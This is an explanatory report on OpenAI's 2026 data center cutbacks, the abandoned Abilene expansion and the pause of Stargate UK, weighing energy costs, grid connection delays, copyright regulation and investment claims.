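# OpenAI's 2026 data center cutbacks and turn to coding, and the pause of Stargate UK

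## What Stargate is and how OpenAI obtains computing power

Stargate is the name that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and its partners use for their program of artificial intelligence data centers. They announced it in January 2025 as a plan to spend up to $500 billion in the United States, and later extended it to other countries, including the United Kingdom. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI gave investors a lower figure for planned computing spending, dropped an expansion of its main site in Texas, closed its video app Sora, told staff to concentrate on coding and business users, and paused the British project, Stargate UK. Observers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement depends on what OpenAI had promised and to whom. Understanding those promises requires knowing how the company gets its computing power.

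### Why models need so many chips

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers. Engineers train it by running trillions of words of text through it, measuring how far off its predictions are, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly. This would take a single chip lifetimes, so companies link tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once, and run them together for weeks or months. The industry calls this computing power "compute".

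Running a model continues to take computing power after training ends. The model produces each answer piece by piece, and each piece requires another pass through the numbers that make up the model, so the work grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Training and running models can largely use the same chips, as can different products, so a company that is short of chips has to choose among these uses.

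The education company DeepLearning.AI observed in *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* that more efficient designs have not removed the need for computing power. OpenAI's argument for buying more, quoted by 秦 (2026) in *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出*, is that more compute makes better models, which make better products, which bring in revenue to pay for more compute. The weak point is timing, because a data center takes years to build and OpenAI needs the revenue when the bills are due.

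### Who builds, who owns and who pays

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". Its first shareholders were to be OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. By September, OpenAI (2025) was using the name more loosely, for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included sites that different partners were building on different terms.

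OpenAI is a customer in most of these projects. At the campus in Abilene, West Texas, it relies on several other companies. Lancium, an energy company, provides the site and its grid connection. Crusoe, the developer, designs and constructs the buildings. Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build* put the project at $15 billion and described it as a joint venture between Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings and operates the computers in them as a cloud service. Nvidia makes the chips. OpenAI commits to paying Oracle for the data center's computing power over several years, under what the industry calls a capacity contract, an offtake agreement or a lease.

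The $15 billion presumably covers the buildings and their power supply, but not most of the equipment inside. Industry executives estimate that a gigawatt of computing power costs around $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025). At that rate, the Abilene campus would cost about $60 billion once full of chips.

OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, its oldest large partner, through the Azure cloud, and also from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. In Britain the supplier was to be Nscale, a "neocloud", one of the newer companies that build or run data centers for AI and rent them out. Even Nvidia's chips mostly reached OpenAI through other companies. *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in December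 2025 that OpenAI's purchases still went through Microsoft and Oracle, though OpenAI "does want to go direct".

The arrangement spares OpenAI most of the construction costs. Its partners borrow the money and build the data centers, and OpenAI pays for the capacity as it uses it. The partners also carry much of the risk if OpenAI changes its mind about a deal it has not yet signed. In a filing that Roytburg reviewed, Nvidia warns shareholders that it must order components more than a year ahead, often on contracts it cannot cancel, and that customers may scale back or fail to find the electricity they need.

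One exception is a data center in Effingham County, Georgia, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and is designing and developing itself. The site will receive 3.2 gigawatts of power in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026) describes it as the first site where OpenAI leads the design and development. OpenAI was not leading that work on any of the projects it dropped in the spring.

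### Announcements, letters of intent, contracts and buildings

The gigawatts in news reports range from ideas in press releases to operating data centers, but the reports tend to add them up as though they were all equally real. A company can abandon an idea much more cheaply than a lease.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025. Its *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the company "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with "the potential to scale" to 31,000 over time. Nscale used nearly the same words. Exploring offtake means considering whether to become a customer, so the wording did not oblige OpenAI to take any chips, although ministers and newspapers could easily read it as an investment.

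In a letter of intent, two companies go further by signing a plan and agreeing to negotiate, usually without binding themselves on the main points. The best-known example is the letter that OpenAI (2025) and Nvidia announced a few days after the British project. It covered at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia intending to invest up to $100 billion as the capacity came into use. Nvidia's shares rose 4 percent. More than two months later, Kress said, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." In February 2026, Nvidia was close to finalizing a $30 billion investment, according to *OpenAI sees $600 billion in compute spending through 2030* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CGTN.

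Tom's Hardware compared several of OpenAI's chip deals. OpenAI has a definitive agreement, meaning a signed contract, with the chipmaker AMD for 6 gigawatts, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the two reach agreed milestones. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt deal with Broadcom, which is helping it develop its own chip, was covered in October 2025 by a term sheet, a summary of the main terms that normally comes before a contract.

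Contracts also may not specify a fixed amount of capacity, and the capacity may not be built yet. OpenAI's July 2025 agreement with Oracle, worth more than $300 billion over five years, is for "up to" 4.5 gigawatts. 鲍 and 张 reported in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that OpenAI's contracts with Oracle came to 6 gigawatts in September 2026, most of it still in development.

One press release can combine capacity at all these stages. On September 23, 2025, OpenAI counted "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" for Stargate. On the same day, Oracle (2025) recorded that one building at Abilene was running and seven more were under construction, in a fact sheet marked as internal that later appeared on a congressman's website. Both companies included a "potential" 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene in a subtotal of more than 5.5 gigawatts. Oracle also included the existing Abilene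 campus in that subtotal, while OpenAI's wording left it out. The total of nearly 7 gigawatts adds up only if the subtotal includes the campus. OpenAI and Oracle gave up the 600-megawatt expansion in March 2026, when two of the campus's eight buildings were complete.

### How much power a chip needs

The industry measures large data centers by the electricity they can draw, because power is often harder to get than land or money. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one nuclear reactor, and can power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to Reuters. The largest single AI campuses announced before OpenAI and Nvidia's 10-gigawatt partnership were 1 to 2 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Nvidia announce 10-gigawatt partnership for AI infrastructure*.

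Plans for Britain come in chips and plans for Texas in gigawatts, so comparing them takes a conversion. Abilene provides one. Its eight buildings have 1.2 gigawatts of power between them, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* gives their capacity as about 400,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the next one, Vera Rubin, was due from the second half of 2026). That makes

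1,200,000 kilowatts ÷ 400,000 chips = 3 kilowatts per chip,

a figure that includes each chip's share of the cooling and other equipment. Crusoe (2025) appears to contradict it, with up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" in each building. An NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 chips, and taken literally this would mean 3.6 million chips per building, each with about 42 watts to run on, less than an old light bulb. Crusoe must have meant 50,000 chips. Eight times 50,000 is 400,000, which agrees with The Decoder.

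At 3 kilowatts each, the 8,000 chips in the first stage of Stargate UK would have needed 24 megawatts, and all 31,000 planned chips about 93. Nscale is building a separate British site for Microsoft, with 23,040 chips and 50 megawatts of "AI capacity". That is about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, perhaps lower because "AI capacity" leaves out some of the cooling. At that rate, all of Stargate UK would need about 67 megawatts.

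Either way, Stargate UK was small. Ninety-three megawatts is 8 percent of Abilene's capacity and less than a sixth of the Texas expansion that OpenAI turned down. At the executives' figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $4.7 billion to build and equip. This is a rough estimate based on American projects, and Nscale and its lenders would have paid much of it initially. OpenAI's plans run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so pausing Stargate UK alone could not have changed its finances much.

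### Cash burn and annualized revenue

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts. Most of what the press reports about its finances comes from unnamed sources or documents written for investors, and two terms in this coverage are easy to misread.

Cash burn, or negative free cash flow, is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash it takes in over a period. A firm that collects $10 million from customers in a year and spends $14 million on staff, rent and equipment has burned $4 million, which it must cover with savings or money from investors or lenders. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts revenue for the year at about $35 billion. Together, these figures imply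 payments of roughly $80 billion.

Cash burn differs from an operating loss, which can include costs that use no cash, such as pay in shares. It also leaves out whatever partners spend on OpenAI's behalf. Planned spending on compute can therefore rise while forecast burn falls, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* when both happened in the summer of 2026. Reporters do not always distinguish between these terms. According to the Reuters text that CGTN carried, OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and "spent $8 billion", which would have left it with a large profit, but the $8 billion is almost certainly the burn.

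Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized, but the company expected only about $35 billion for the calendar year because the earlier quarters were smaller. A growing company's annualized revenue is always higher than its revenue over the previous 12 months. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, cites OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, for annualized revenue above $20 billion in 2025. Actual revenue that year was $13 billion, according to the Reuters report.

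### The events of 2026

The main dates are these:

- February 20: reports that OpenAI is telling investors it will spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, after earlier talk of $1.4 trillion in commitments.
- March 6: news that OpenAI and Oracle will not expand Abilene beyond 1.2 gigawatts.
- March 16: the call to OpenAI's staff to concentrate on coding and business users.
- March 24: the end of Sora.
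- April 9: the pause of Stargate UK.
- April 15: OpenAI's withdrawal from a similar project in Norway.
- July 22: reports of a higher spending plan, $750 billion by 2030, which Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, summarized.
- September 18: a *Financial Times* report of a July presentation with about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.
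- December 1: The Information's report that cash burn for 2026 will be about 80 percent above forecast.

On the day of the British pause, the news site Semafor described the pause, the decision in Texas, the closing of the video app and the new focus on coding and business users as parts of a shift in OpenAI's investment strategy, under pressure from Anthropic, Google and Meta. All of this happened within five weeks, which makes a connection plausible. The decisions may still have had separate causes, and the people closest to them gave different reasons.

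OpenAI attributed the pause to British regulation and energy costs. Its head of compute, Sachin Katti, wrote of Texas that the company had preferred to put the extra capacity in other locations, which suggests a second explanation, that it had better sites elsewhere. Semafor's mention of Sora and coding fits a third, that chips were scarce and OpenAI moved them to the products that mattered most. A fourth is that OpenAI was short of money. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) presented the pause as part of an effort to rein in spending before the company sold shares to the public. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a company short of cash or chips has more reason to care about the price of British electricity.

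## OpenAI's stated reasons for pausing Stargate UK

### The plan of September 2025

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK on September 16, 2025, to coincide with President Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. Nscale would provide the data centers and Nvidia the chips. OpenAI might rent 8,000 chips at first and eventually 31,000. The partners expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle that already had some data centers. Cobalt Park would be part of a new AI Growth Zone, an area the government designates for faster planning and power connections.

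Many news reports name Blyth, on the coast to the north, as a second Stargate UK site. Blyth is in the same growth zone, but its large campus is a project of QTS, a data center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone. The government described Blackstone's investment as separate from Stargate UK.

OpenAI wanted its models to run in Britain for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", and gave public services, finance, research and national security as examples. A hospital or ministry may be unable or unwilling to send its records to a computer in Texas. If the model runs near Newcastle, the records stay in the country and under British law, although OpenAI is still an American company. The industry calls such local computing power "sovereign". Ordinary ChatGPT users in Britain already had the service and did not need the models to run locally.

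The government described the plan more firmly than OpenAI, which had promised only to "explore" it. The UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* said "the first phase will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs". Nscale put its "overall commitment" to Britain at up to 58,640 Nvidia chips. That total consists of 23,040 chips for Microsoft at Loughton, northeast of London, 4,600 for a cloud service with Nvidia, and the full 31,000 for Stargate UK. The Stargate UK chips, which OpenAI had agreed only to consider, therefore made up more than half of the total.

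### The statement of April 9

Politico first reported the pause, and OpenAI confirmed it by email on April 9, 2026. OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. It did not say when, or at what energy price, it would resume the project.

The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* has the fullest text of the statement. In it, OpenAI said that London is home to its largest research hub outside the United States, and that it was hiring and expanding there. It also said it would honor its July 2025 memorandum of understanding with the government to bring its models into public services. OpenAI therefore kept the parts of its British business that depend on staff and customers, and paused the part that needs a great deal of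 electricity. This fits the reasons it gave, but a company that wanted to save money might also have paused the expensive part.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that it was working on "the right conditions for investment", using OpenAI's phrase, and was still talking to OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Bergen, in *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data centre citing energy costs*, a spokesperson added that the UK's AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since Labour came to power in 2024. Nscale declined to comment.

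Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, told The National that when global firms blame energy costs and uncertain regulation, "it tells you everything about the direction of travel". He also accused Labour of "courting big tech headlines" while neglecting British start-ups. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because if Stargate UK was mostly publicity, its loss is weak evidence that electricity is too expensive.

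### The price of electricity

OpenAI had good grounds for complaining about the price of electricity. In *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact examined government data and found that British industry paid more for electricity in 2024, both with and without taxes, than industry in any other reporting member of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

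The size of Britain's electricity price gap depends on which countries it is compared with. The most quoted figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), which says British industrial power costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* gives the same multiple for the United States, but dates it to 2023, and puts the premium over Germany and France at only about 50 percent. *Cost of doing business*, by the business lobby CBI, puts British prices nearly two-thirds above the IEA median. A company choosing between Newcastle and Frankfurt would therefore face a much smaller price difference than one choosing between Newcastle and Texas.

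Gas is a large part of the reason British electricity is expensive. In Britain's wholesale market, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them, and this is often a gas plant. Britain relies on gas so heavily that a rise in gas prices quickly raises electricity bills, although the research charity Nesta points out that the country does not pay unusually high prices for the gas itself.

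Electricity costs were a serious worry in the spring of 2026. The US-Israeli war with Iran had in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes, according to PwC's *Powered up or priced out?* (2026). The International Monetary Fund had warned in March that Britain was particularly exposed because of its gas-fired power stations. A data center operator would naturally hesitate to commit to buying electricity for many years in these conditions.

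The war had barely begun to raise businesses' electricity costs by the time of the pause, however. The UK government's *Quarterly energy prices* (2026) puts the average non-domestic price in the first quarter at 24.14 pence per kilowatt-hour, including the Climate Change Levy, 6.2 percent lower than a year before. Intratec's *Track Electricity Prices* puts industrial electricity at 22.2 pence in April, 5.1 percent higher than a year before. The two series cover different customers, so they do not show a fall followed by a rise. They do suggest that the change since September was small compared with the gap between British prices and those in other countries, which already existed when OpenAI announced the project. The war made the outlook for prices worse, but OpenAI had known for months that electricity in Britain was expensive.

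There is a further difficulty with the price argument, which comes from the purpose of the project. If a British ministry needs a model to run in Britain, cheap power in Texas is no substitute. What matters then is whether such customers will pay enough to cover British costs. OpenAI did not publish any estimate of that demand. Its complaint about energy may amount to saying that the demand was too small, at least at the prices it would have had to charge. (How much dearer power would have added to the total bill is a separate calculation, which the comparison with OpenAI's withdrawal from Norway takes up later.)

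### The wait for a grid connection

Besides the price of electricity, data center developers face a long wait to connect to the grid. Requests for connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and data centers accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts of the queue, The Next Web reported. A developer can put up a building in 18 to 24 months but may wait three to eight years for power. Much of the queue is probably speculative, because developers can request power for projects they never build, but serious projects still have to wait behind those requests.

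A developer who applied for a grid connection on the day Stargate UK was announced could have expected power between late 2028 and late 2033. OpenAI was discussing early 2026 for the first 8,000 chips, so they could only have gone to a site that already had a connection.

Cobalt Park already had a grid connection, and has about 35 megawatts of data center capacity, according to Computer Weekly. The first 8,000 chips, at 24 megawatts, would have taken about two-thirds of that, and other customers were presumably using some of it. All 31,000 chips would have needed more than two and a half times the present capacity. The partners intended to use other sites as well, but it seems unlikely that they could have powered all the chips without joining the queue for new grid connections.

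This may be a better argument for the pause than the one OpenAI made. In its statement, OpenAI cited the cost of energy but not the wait for it. The wait might be part of what it meant by "regulation", since official rules determine who gets connected and when, but that is a guess.

### Which regulation OpenAI meant

OpenAI's statement names no law, regulator or bill. The link with copyright comes from reporters. The Next Web wrote that the company had cited an unfavorable environment around AI copyright, and Computer Weekly wrote that its concern was "particularly in copyright", but the OpenAI quotes in both articles mention "regulation" but not copyright. Bergen's report for Bloomberg does not mention copyright. OpenAI may have told some journalists more than it put in writing, but if so, none of them quoted it.

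Britain does have an unresolved dispute over AI and copyright. AI companies train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, and British law leaves it unclear when they may do so. The government preferred a broad exception for "text and data mining", which would allow developers to train on published work unless the owner opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected this. Publishers, news organizations and the creative industries argued that companies would use their work without payment or meaningful consent. The government then put off any change to the law.

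According to The Next Web, this might affect a data center because a building in Britain creates a legal presence there. If Britain adopts stricter rules than the United States, OpenAI could face liability or costs that it would avoid at home. By waiting, it could learn the rules before committing money.

The copyright argument is weaker than the one about electricity. The copyright dispute is mainly about training models, and OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place for running them. Training could continue in Texas. OpenAI also already has a legal presence in Britain, with paying customers and a research hub that it was expanding on the day it paused the data centers. If it were worried about having a legal presence there, expanding the research hub would seem harder to explain than renting data center capacity. Copyright might still matter to OpenAI as a bargaining point, because the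 government wanted the data centers and OpenAI wanted a permissive law.

PE Media Network, an energy trade publication, suggested that the pause "may have been an attempt to secure more regulatory concessions", although energy costs were "undoubtedly a factor". A company trying to bargain would have good reason to be vague about "regulation" and to pause a project instead of canceling it. No published evidence shows what OpenAI asked for, if it asked for anything.

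### The Guardian's investigations

All of these reasons make sense only if the project could have gone ahead under better conditions. The *Guardian* questioned that assumption in two investigations, one before the pause and one after. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) summarized both.

The first, in March 2026, concerned Nscale's other large British project, the Loughton data center for Microsoft. The reporter Aisha Down visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard and no sign of construction. Nscale had said in September that it had "confirmed" its British investment by buying the land, but the land records still showed another company as the owner. The newspaper also found that the government had issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

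The second, published on July 3, covered Cobalt Park. OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before announcing the project. The newspaper also reported that there were no recorded meetings there between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. The Next Web added that no one had applied for planning permission and construction had not begun.

It would not be strange for OpenAI to skip a visit, since it was to be the tenant and Nscale was responsible for choosing the building. The lack of planning applications proves little about the first 8,000 chips, which could have gone into existing halls, but it is stronger evidence about the 31,000. A lack of recorded meetings does not mean a lack of contact, and Nscale had some connection to the region. Newcastle University's *AI Growth Zone taskforce to accelerate jobs, skills and growth* (2025), dated eight days after the announcement,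 lists the company in a coalition with local universities and training providers that was supposed to speed up planning and construction. Joining a taskforce does not require much involvement, though. Developers who want tens of megawatts and possibly a new building normally need to talk to the council at some point, and by April the date for the first chips had already passed.

The money was even less definite than the buildings. Ministers announced that the growth zone would bring in £30 billion. According to their press release, Blackstone had committed £10 billion to Blyth, and the zone's designation provided "the potential for an additional £20 billion in investment from future partners". They did not name any of these partners. The *Guardian* concluded that this £20 billion appeared to be hypothetical, and the wording supports that conclusion. Stargate UK could not have filled the gap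 either. OpenAI never disclosed a figure for the project, but the rough estimate of $4.7 billion for all 31,000 chips comes to about £3.5 billion, less than a fifth of the £20 billion.

The science department acknowledged to the *Guardian* in March that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments", so the totals ministers had been announcing were the companies' own figures. The newspaper called the results "phantom investments". It traced the same method back to January 2025, when the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan counted £14 billion in private commitments. OpenAI's public position was still the one it gave in April, that it was exploring the project. Nscale still says it will build in Britain, and told reporters in October that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other British sites.

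### How much there was to pause

In September OpenAI said it "will explore" renting chips, and in April it said it would "continue to explore" doing so. Taken literally, these statements mean the pause changed nothing. OpenAI had announced no contract that it would have to break, and no builders had to leave Cobalt Park. The timing also suggests that a decision was due anyway. OpenAI had given itself the first quarter of 2026 to explore the first 8,000 chips, and that quarter ended nine days before the April statement. It then had to sign an agreement, set a new date or admit that it was not going ahead.

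The pause did some harm. Nscale had included the chips in its figures and may have relied on them, and the government had promised the region jobs. OpenAI also lost goodwill with a government whose business it wanted. It could have delayed that loss by letting the project stall without an announcement, as happens with many planned data centers. Its choice to make a statement suggests that it had considered the project and decided against it for now.

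Stargate UK was a loose plan on which OpenAI had spent little or nothing, so even a modest doubt about electricity prices, cash, or demand from British ministries would have been enough to pause it. A company needs a stronger reason to abandon a half-built data center, because it loses what it has spent. Energy costs can therefore be a true reason for the pause without being large enough to stop a project that OpenAI badly wanted.

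QTS had more at stake in the same growth zone. After OpenAI's announcement, it stressed that it remained committed to its campus at Blyth, where the council had approved details of the first phase in December, Place North East reported. QTS faces the same British electricity market. Its position is somewhat easier because data center landlords usually pass the power bill on to their tenants, but it still has to find tenants willing to pay.

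### Microsoft's exit from Loughton

Microsoft's project at Loughton provided the best evidence that British conditions can stop a serious project, six months after OpenAI's pause. Microsoft had gone further there than OpenAI had at Cobalt Park. It had agreed to lease the capacity, which could later grow to 90 megawatts, and Nscale planned to install the chips in early 2027.

On September 29, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that grid officials had told Nscale they did not expect to supply the site with power until the 2030s. The *Telegraph* reported on October 18 that Microsoft was leaving, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day. Microsoft's spokesperson said the decision "relates to a single site", while Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and was looking for other sources of power, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Microsoft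 exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) reported that Microsoft had been the only customer Nscale had publicly announced for the site.

Microsoft was not short of money, and it still has large contracts with Nscale elsewhere. In Portugal, Nscale is investing €695 million to supply Microsoft with 66,000 chips, more than twice the number in the whole Stargate UK plan. What happened at Loughton is therefore difficult to explain by anything except the site, which supports OpenAI's general claim that Britain is a hard place to build.

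Loughton is weaker evidence for OpenAI's specific complaint, which was about the cost of electricity, because Microsoft left over the wait for it. The shortage is also on London's grid, some 250 miles from Cobalt Park, which is in a region that the government chose partly for its access to renewable energy. A smaller project also points to the wait rather than the cost. The Next Web reported in July that Nscale, Nvidia and the telecoms company BT are going ahead with up to 14 megawatts of sovereign computing power at three existing BT sites. BT's customers will pay British prices too, but BT could offer existing buildings that presumably already had power.

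OpenAI's pause and Microsoft's exit removed the expected customers for 54,040, or 92 percent, of the 58,640 chips that Nscale announced for Britain in September 2025. Nscale has hardly suffered. Its contracts worldwide have grown to more than $103 billion, and Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of them, according to Patrizio.

### After the pause

By early December 2026, OpenAI had announced neither a restart nor a cancellation of Stargate UK, but some reporters no longer distinguished a paused project from a cancelled one. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, stated in October that OpenAI "withdrew" from the partnership.

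The two conditions that OpenAI named have not clearly improved. Full Fact's comparison of industrial electricity prices still used 2024 figures in September 2026, so no newer ranking shows Britain catching up. The government has meanwhile raised its ambitions. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant*, published on October 28, 2026, estimates that the country will need 6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030, more than 60 times what Stargate UK would have used at full size. The government's reason is close to the one OpenAI gave in 2025: hospitals, the armed forces and other critical services should not depend entirely on computers abroad.

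The covenant offers "additional government action" to large data centers that meet certain tests, such as agreeing a plan to invest in the local area and reporting their energy and water use every year. Its first heading, "Lower electricity bills", refers mainly to the bills of households and other businesses, so it does little to answer OpenAI. Data centers are to cover "any energy costs they create". They must also make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request, which could help serious projects if it removes speculative ones from the queue. In November the growth minister called data centers "essential infrastructure" and ruled out slowing their construction, according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026).

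## The case that OpenAI was choosing better sites

OpenAI gave up its Texas expansion a month before it paused Stargate UK, and it did not blame conditions in Texas. Sachin Katti, its head of compute, wrote on X that the company had considered enlarging the Abilene campus "but ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He added that it had more than half a dozen American sites under development (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). On the day the news broke, Reuters cited an unnamed source who said the capacity would go to another campus already under construction (Babu and Singh, 2026, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*).

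If this is right, OpenAI moved some planned capacity to other sites, and its cutbacks in the spring of 2026 look less like a retreat. Stargate UK could then be another site that OpenAI judged worse than the alternatives.

### What the companies dropped

Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had been in talks since mid-2025 to increase the Abilene campus's power from 1.2 to roughly 2 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. They reached preliminary agreements but never completed a lease for the "potential" 600-megawatt expansion announced that September. The lease talks ended in March, but work on the campus's eight buildings continued, as did Oracle's separate agreement to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI in addition to the original campus.

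The published figures do not quite add up, since 1.2 gigawatts plus 600 megawatts is 1.8 gigawatts. This is probably because the industry counts power in two ways. Total facility power includes cooling and lighting, while IT power is only what reaches the computers. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's data center directory, lists 824 megawatts of IT power for the eight buildings, or 69 percent of their total. If the 600 megawatts was IT power, the expansion would have needed about 870 megawatts in total at the same ratio, bringing the site to nearly 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which kind it meant.

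### The reported causes

Bloomberg first reported the decision on March 6 in *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Its unnamed sources said negotiations had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

Financing an expansion at Abilene would have been difficult for almost anyone. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost of his company's data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants but not the chips. A typical building without its own power plant costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. At Lochmiller's rate, another 800 megawatts would cost about $15 billion, excluding chips. Oracle, which would have leased the buildings, already had three to four times as much debt as equity, an S&P Global analyst told Fortune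 (2026).

Oracle could still pay for other projects, however. Four days after the Bloomberg report, Oracle (2026) told investors that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts of capacity for the next three years, and that over 90 percent of it was fully funded. Lenders had therefore not stopped backing Oracle's data centers altogether. They may have disliked the terms of this project, or Oracle may have preferred to borrow for others.

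"Changing needs" is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware, summarizing the Bloomberg report, mentions shifting capacity forecasts but not whether they rose or fell. A lower forecast would count against Katti's account, and OpenAI had given investors a lower figure for total compute spending two weeks earlier. But OpenAI might instead have wanted the same amount of capacity at a different time, or with different chips.

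Anissa Gardizy of The Information wrote on March 9 that OpenAI had declined the expansion several weeks earlier. Oracle had still planned to go ahead for a different AI customer, and only later dropped the idea. Gardizy also rejected the suggestion that demand for AI computing was cooling.

She said the "real reason" for OpenAI's decision was that the expansion site would not have power for roughly a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The Decoder also reported a delay of at least a year, and said OpenAI planned to buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for a different data center.

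The last reported cause is winter weather, which disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene in early 2026 and put "several" buildings out of action for days. Epoch AI estimated that only two of the eight buildings were fully operational at the time, so the outage probably affected both of those or some that were still being fitted out. Two summaries of Bloomberg's reporting differ on whose relations suffered. Tom's Hardware wrote that the outage strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, whereas TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* said it damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe.

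OpenAI's next Texas campus, in Shackelford County, is only 20 kilometers from the first, so bad weather is a poor reason to prefer it. Distrust of Crusoe would be a better reason, because another developer, Vantage, is building the new campus.

### Oracle's denials

On March 9, Oracle responded in a post on X, calling the media reports "false and incorrect". It said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", that two buildings were fully operational and the rest on track, and that it had completed leasing for the additional 4.5 gigawatts.

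None of this contradicted Bloomberg's report. Ed Ludlow, one of the reporters, replied that the expansion lease was off but the 4.5-gigawatt agreement "remains on track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle was in effect answering other outlets, which had shortened the story until it sounded as though the whole data center had been canceled. Oracle did not say whether the expansion lease was canceled, who had withdrawn first or where the 600 megawatts would go. A screenshot of a LinkedIn post in which an insider seemed to confirm the cancellation was apparently fake.

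Oracle went further the next day, when it reported its quarterly results. It wrote that Abilene "remains on schedule" and that any claim of a delay to the planned capacity was inaccurate. This is hard to reconcile with its September 2025 fact sheet, in which it expected the remaining seven buildings to be complete in mid-2026. Later in March, Crusoe (2026) gave the end of the year as the completion date. Oracle had reason to be sensitive about the subject, because shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about data center construction.

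### Whether to wait for newer chips

The delay in power supply matters partly because chips improve quickly. Vera Rubin was due to ship before the Abilene expansion would have electricity. Tom's Hardware argued that filling the new buildings with existing Blackwell chips would have meant paying for hardware that was a generation behind before the buildings opened.

A simple calculation shows how much better a new chip must be to justify waiting for it. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and will use whatever it buys until a date five years from now. It can buy Blackwell chips today and run them for five years, or wait a year, buy Vera Rubin chips and run them for four. Call Blackwell's output per year 1, and let *g* be the output per dollar of the new chips relative to the old. Waiting pays if

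4 × *g* > 5, or *g* > 1.25.

Over five years, the new chips need to be only 25 percent better to make up for the lost year. Over three years, they would need to be 50 percent better, because the lost year is a larger share of the total.

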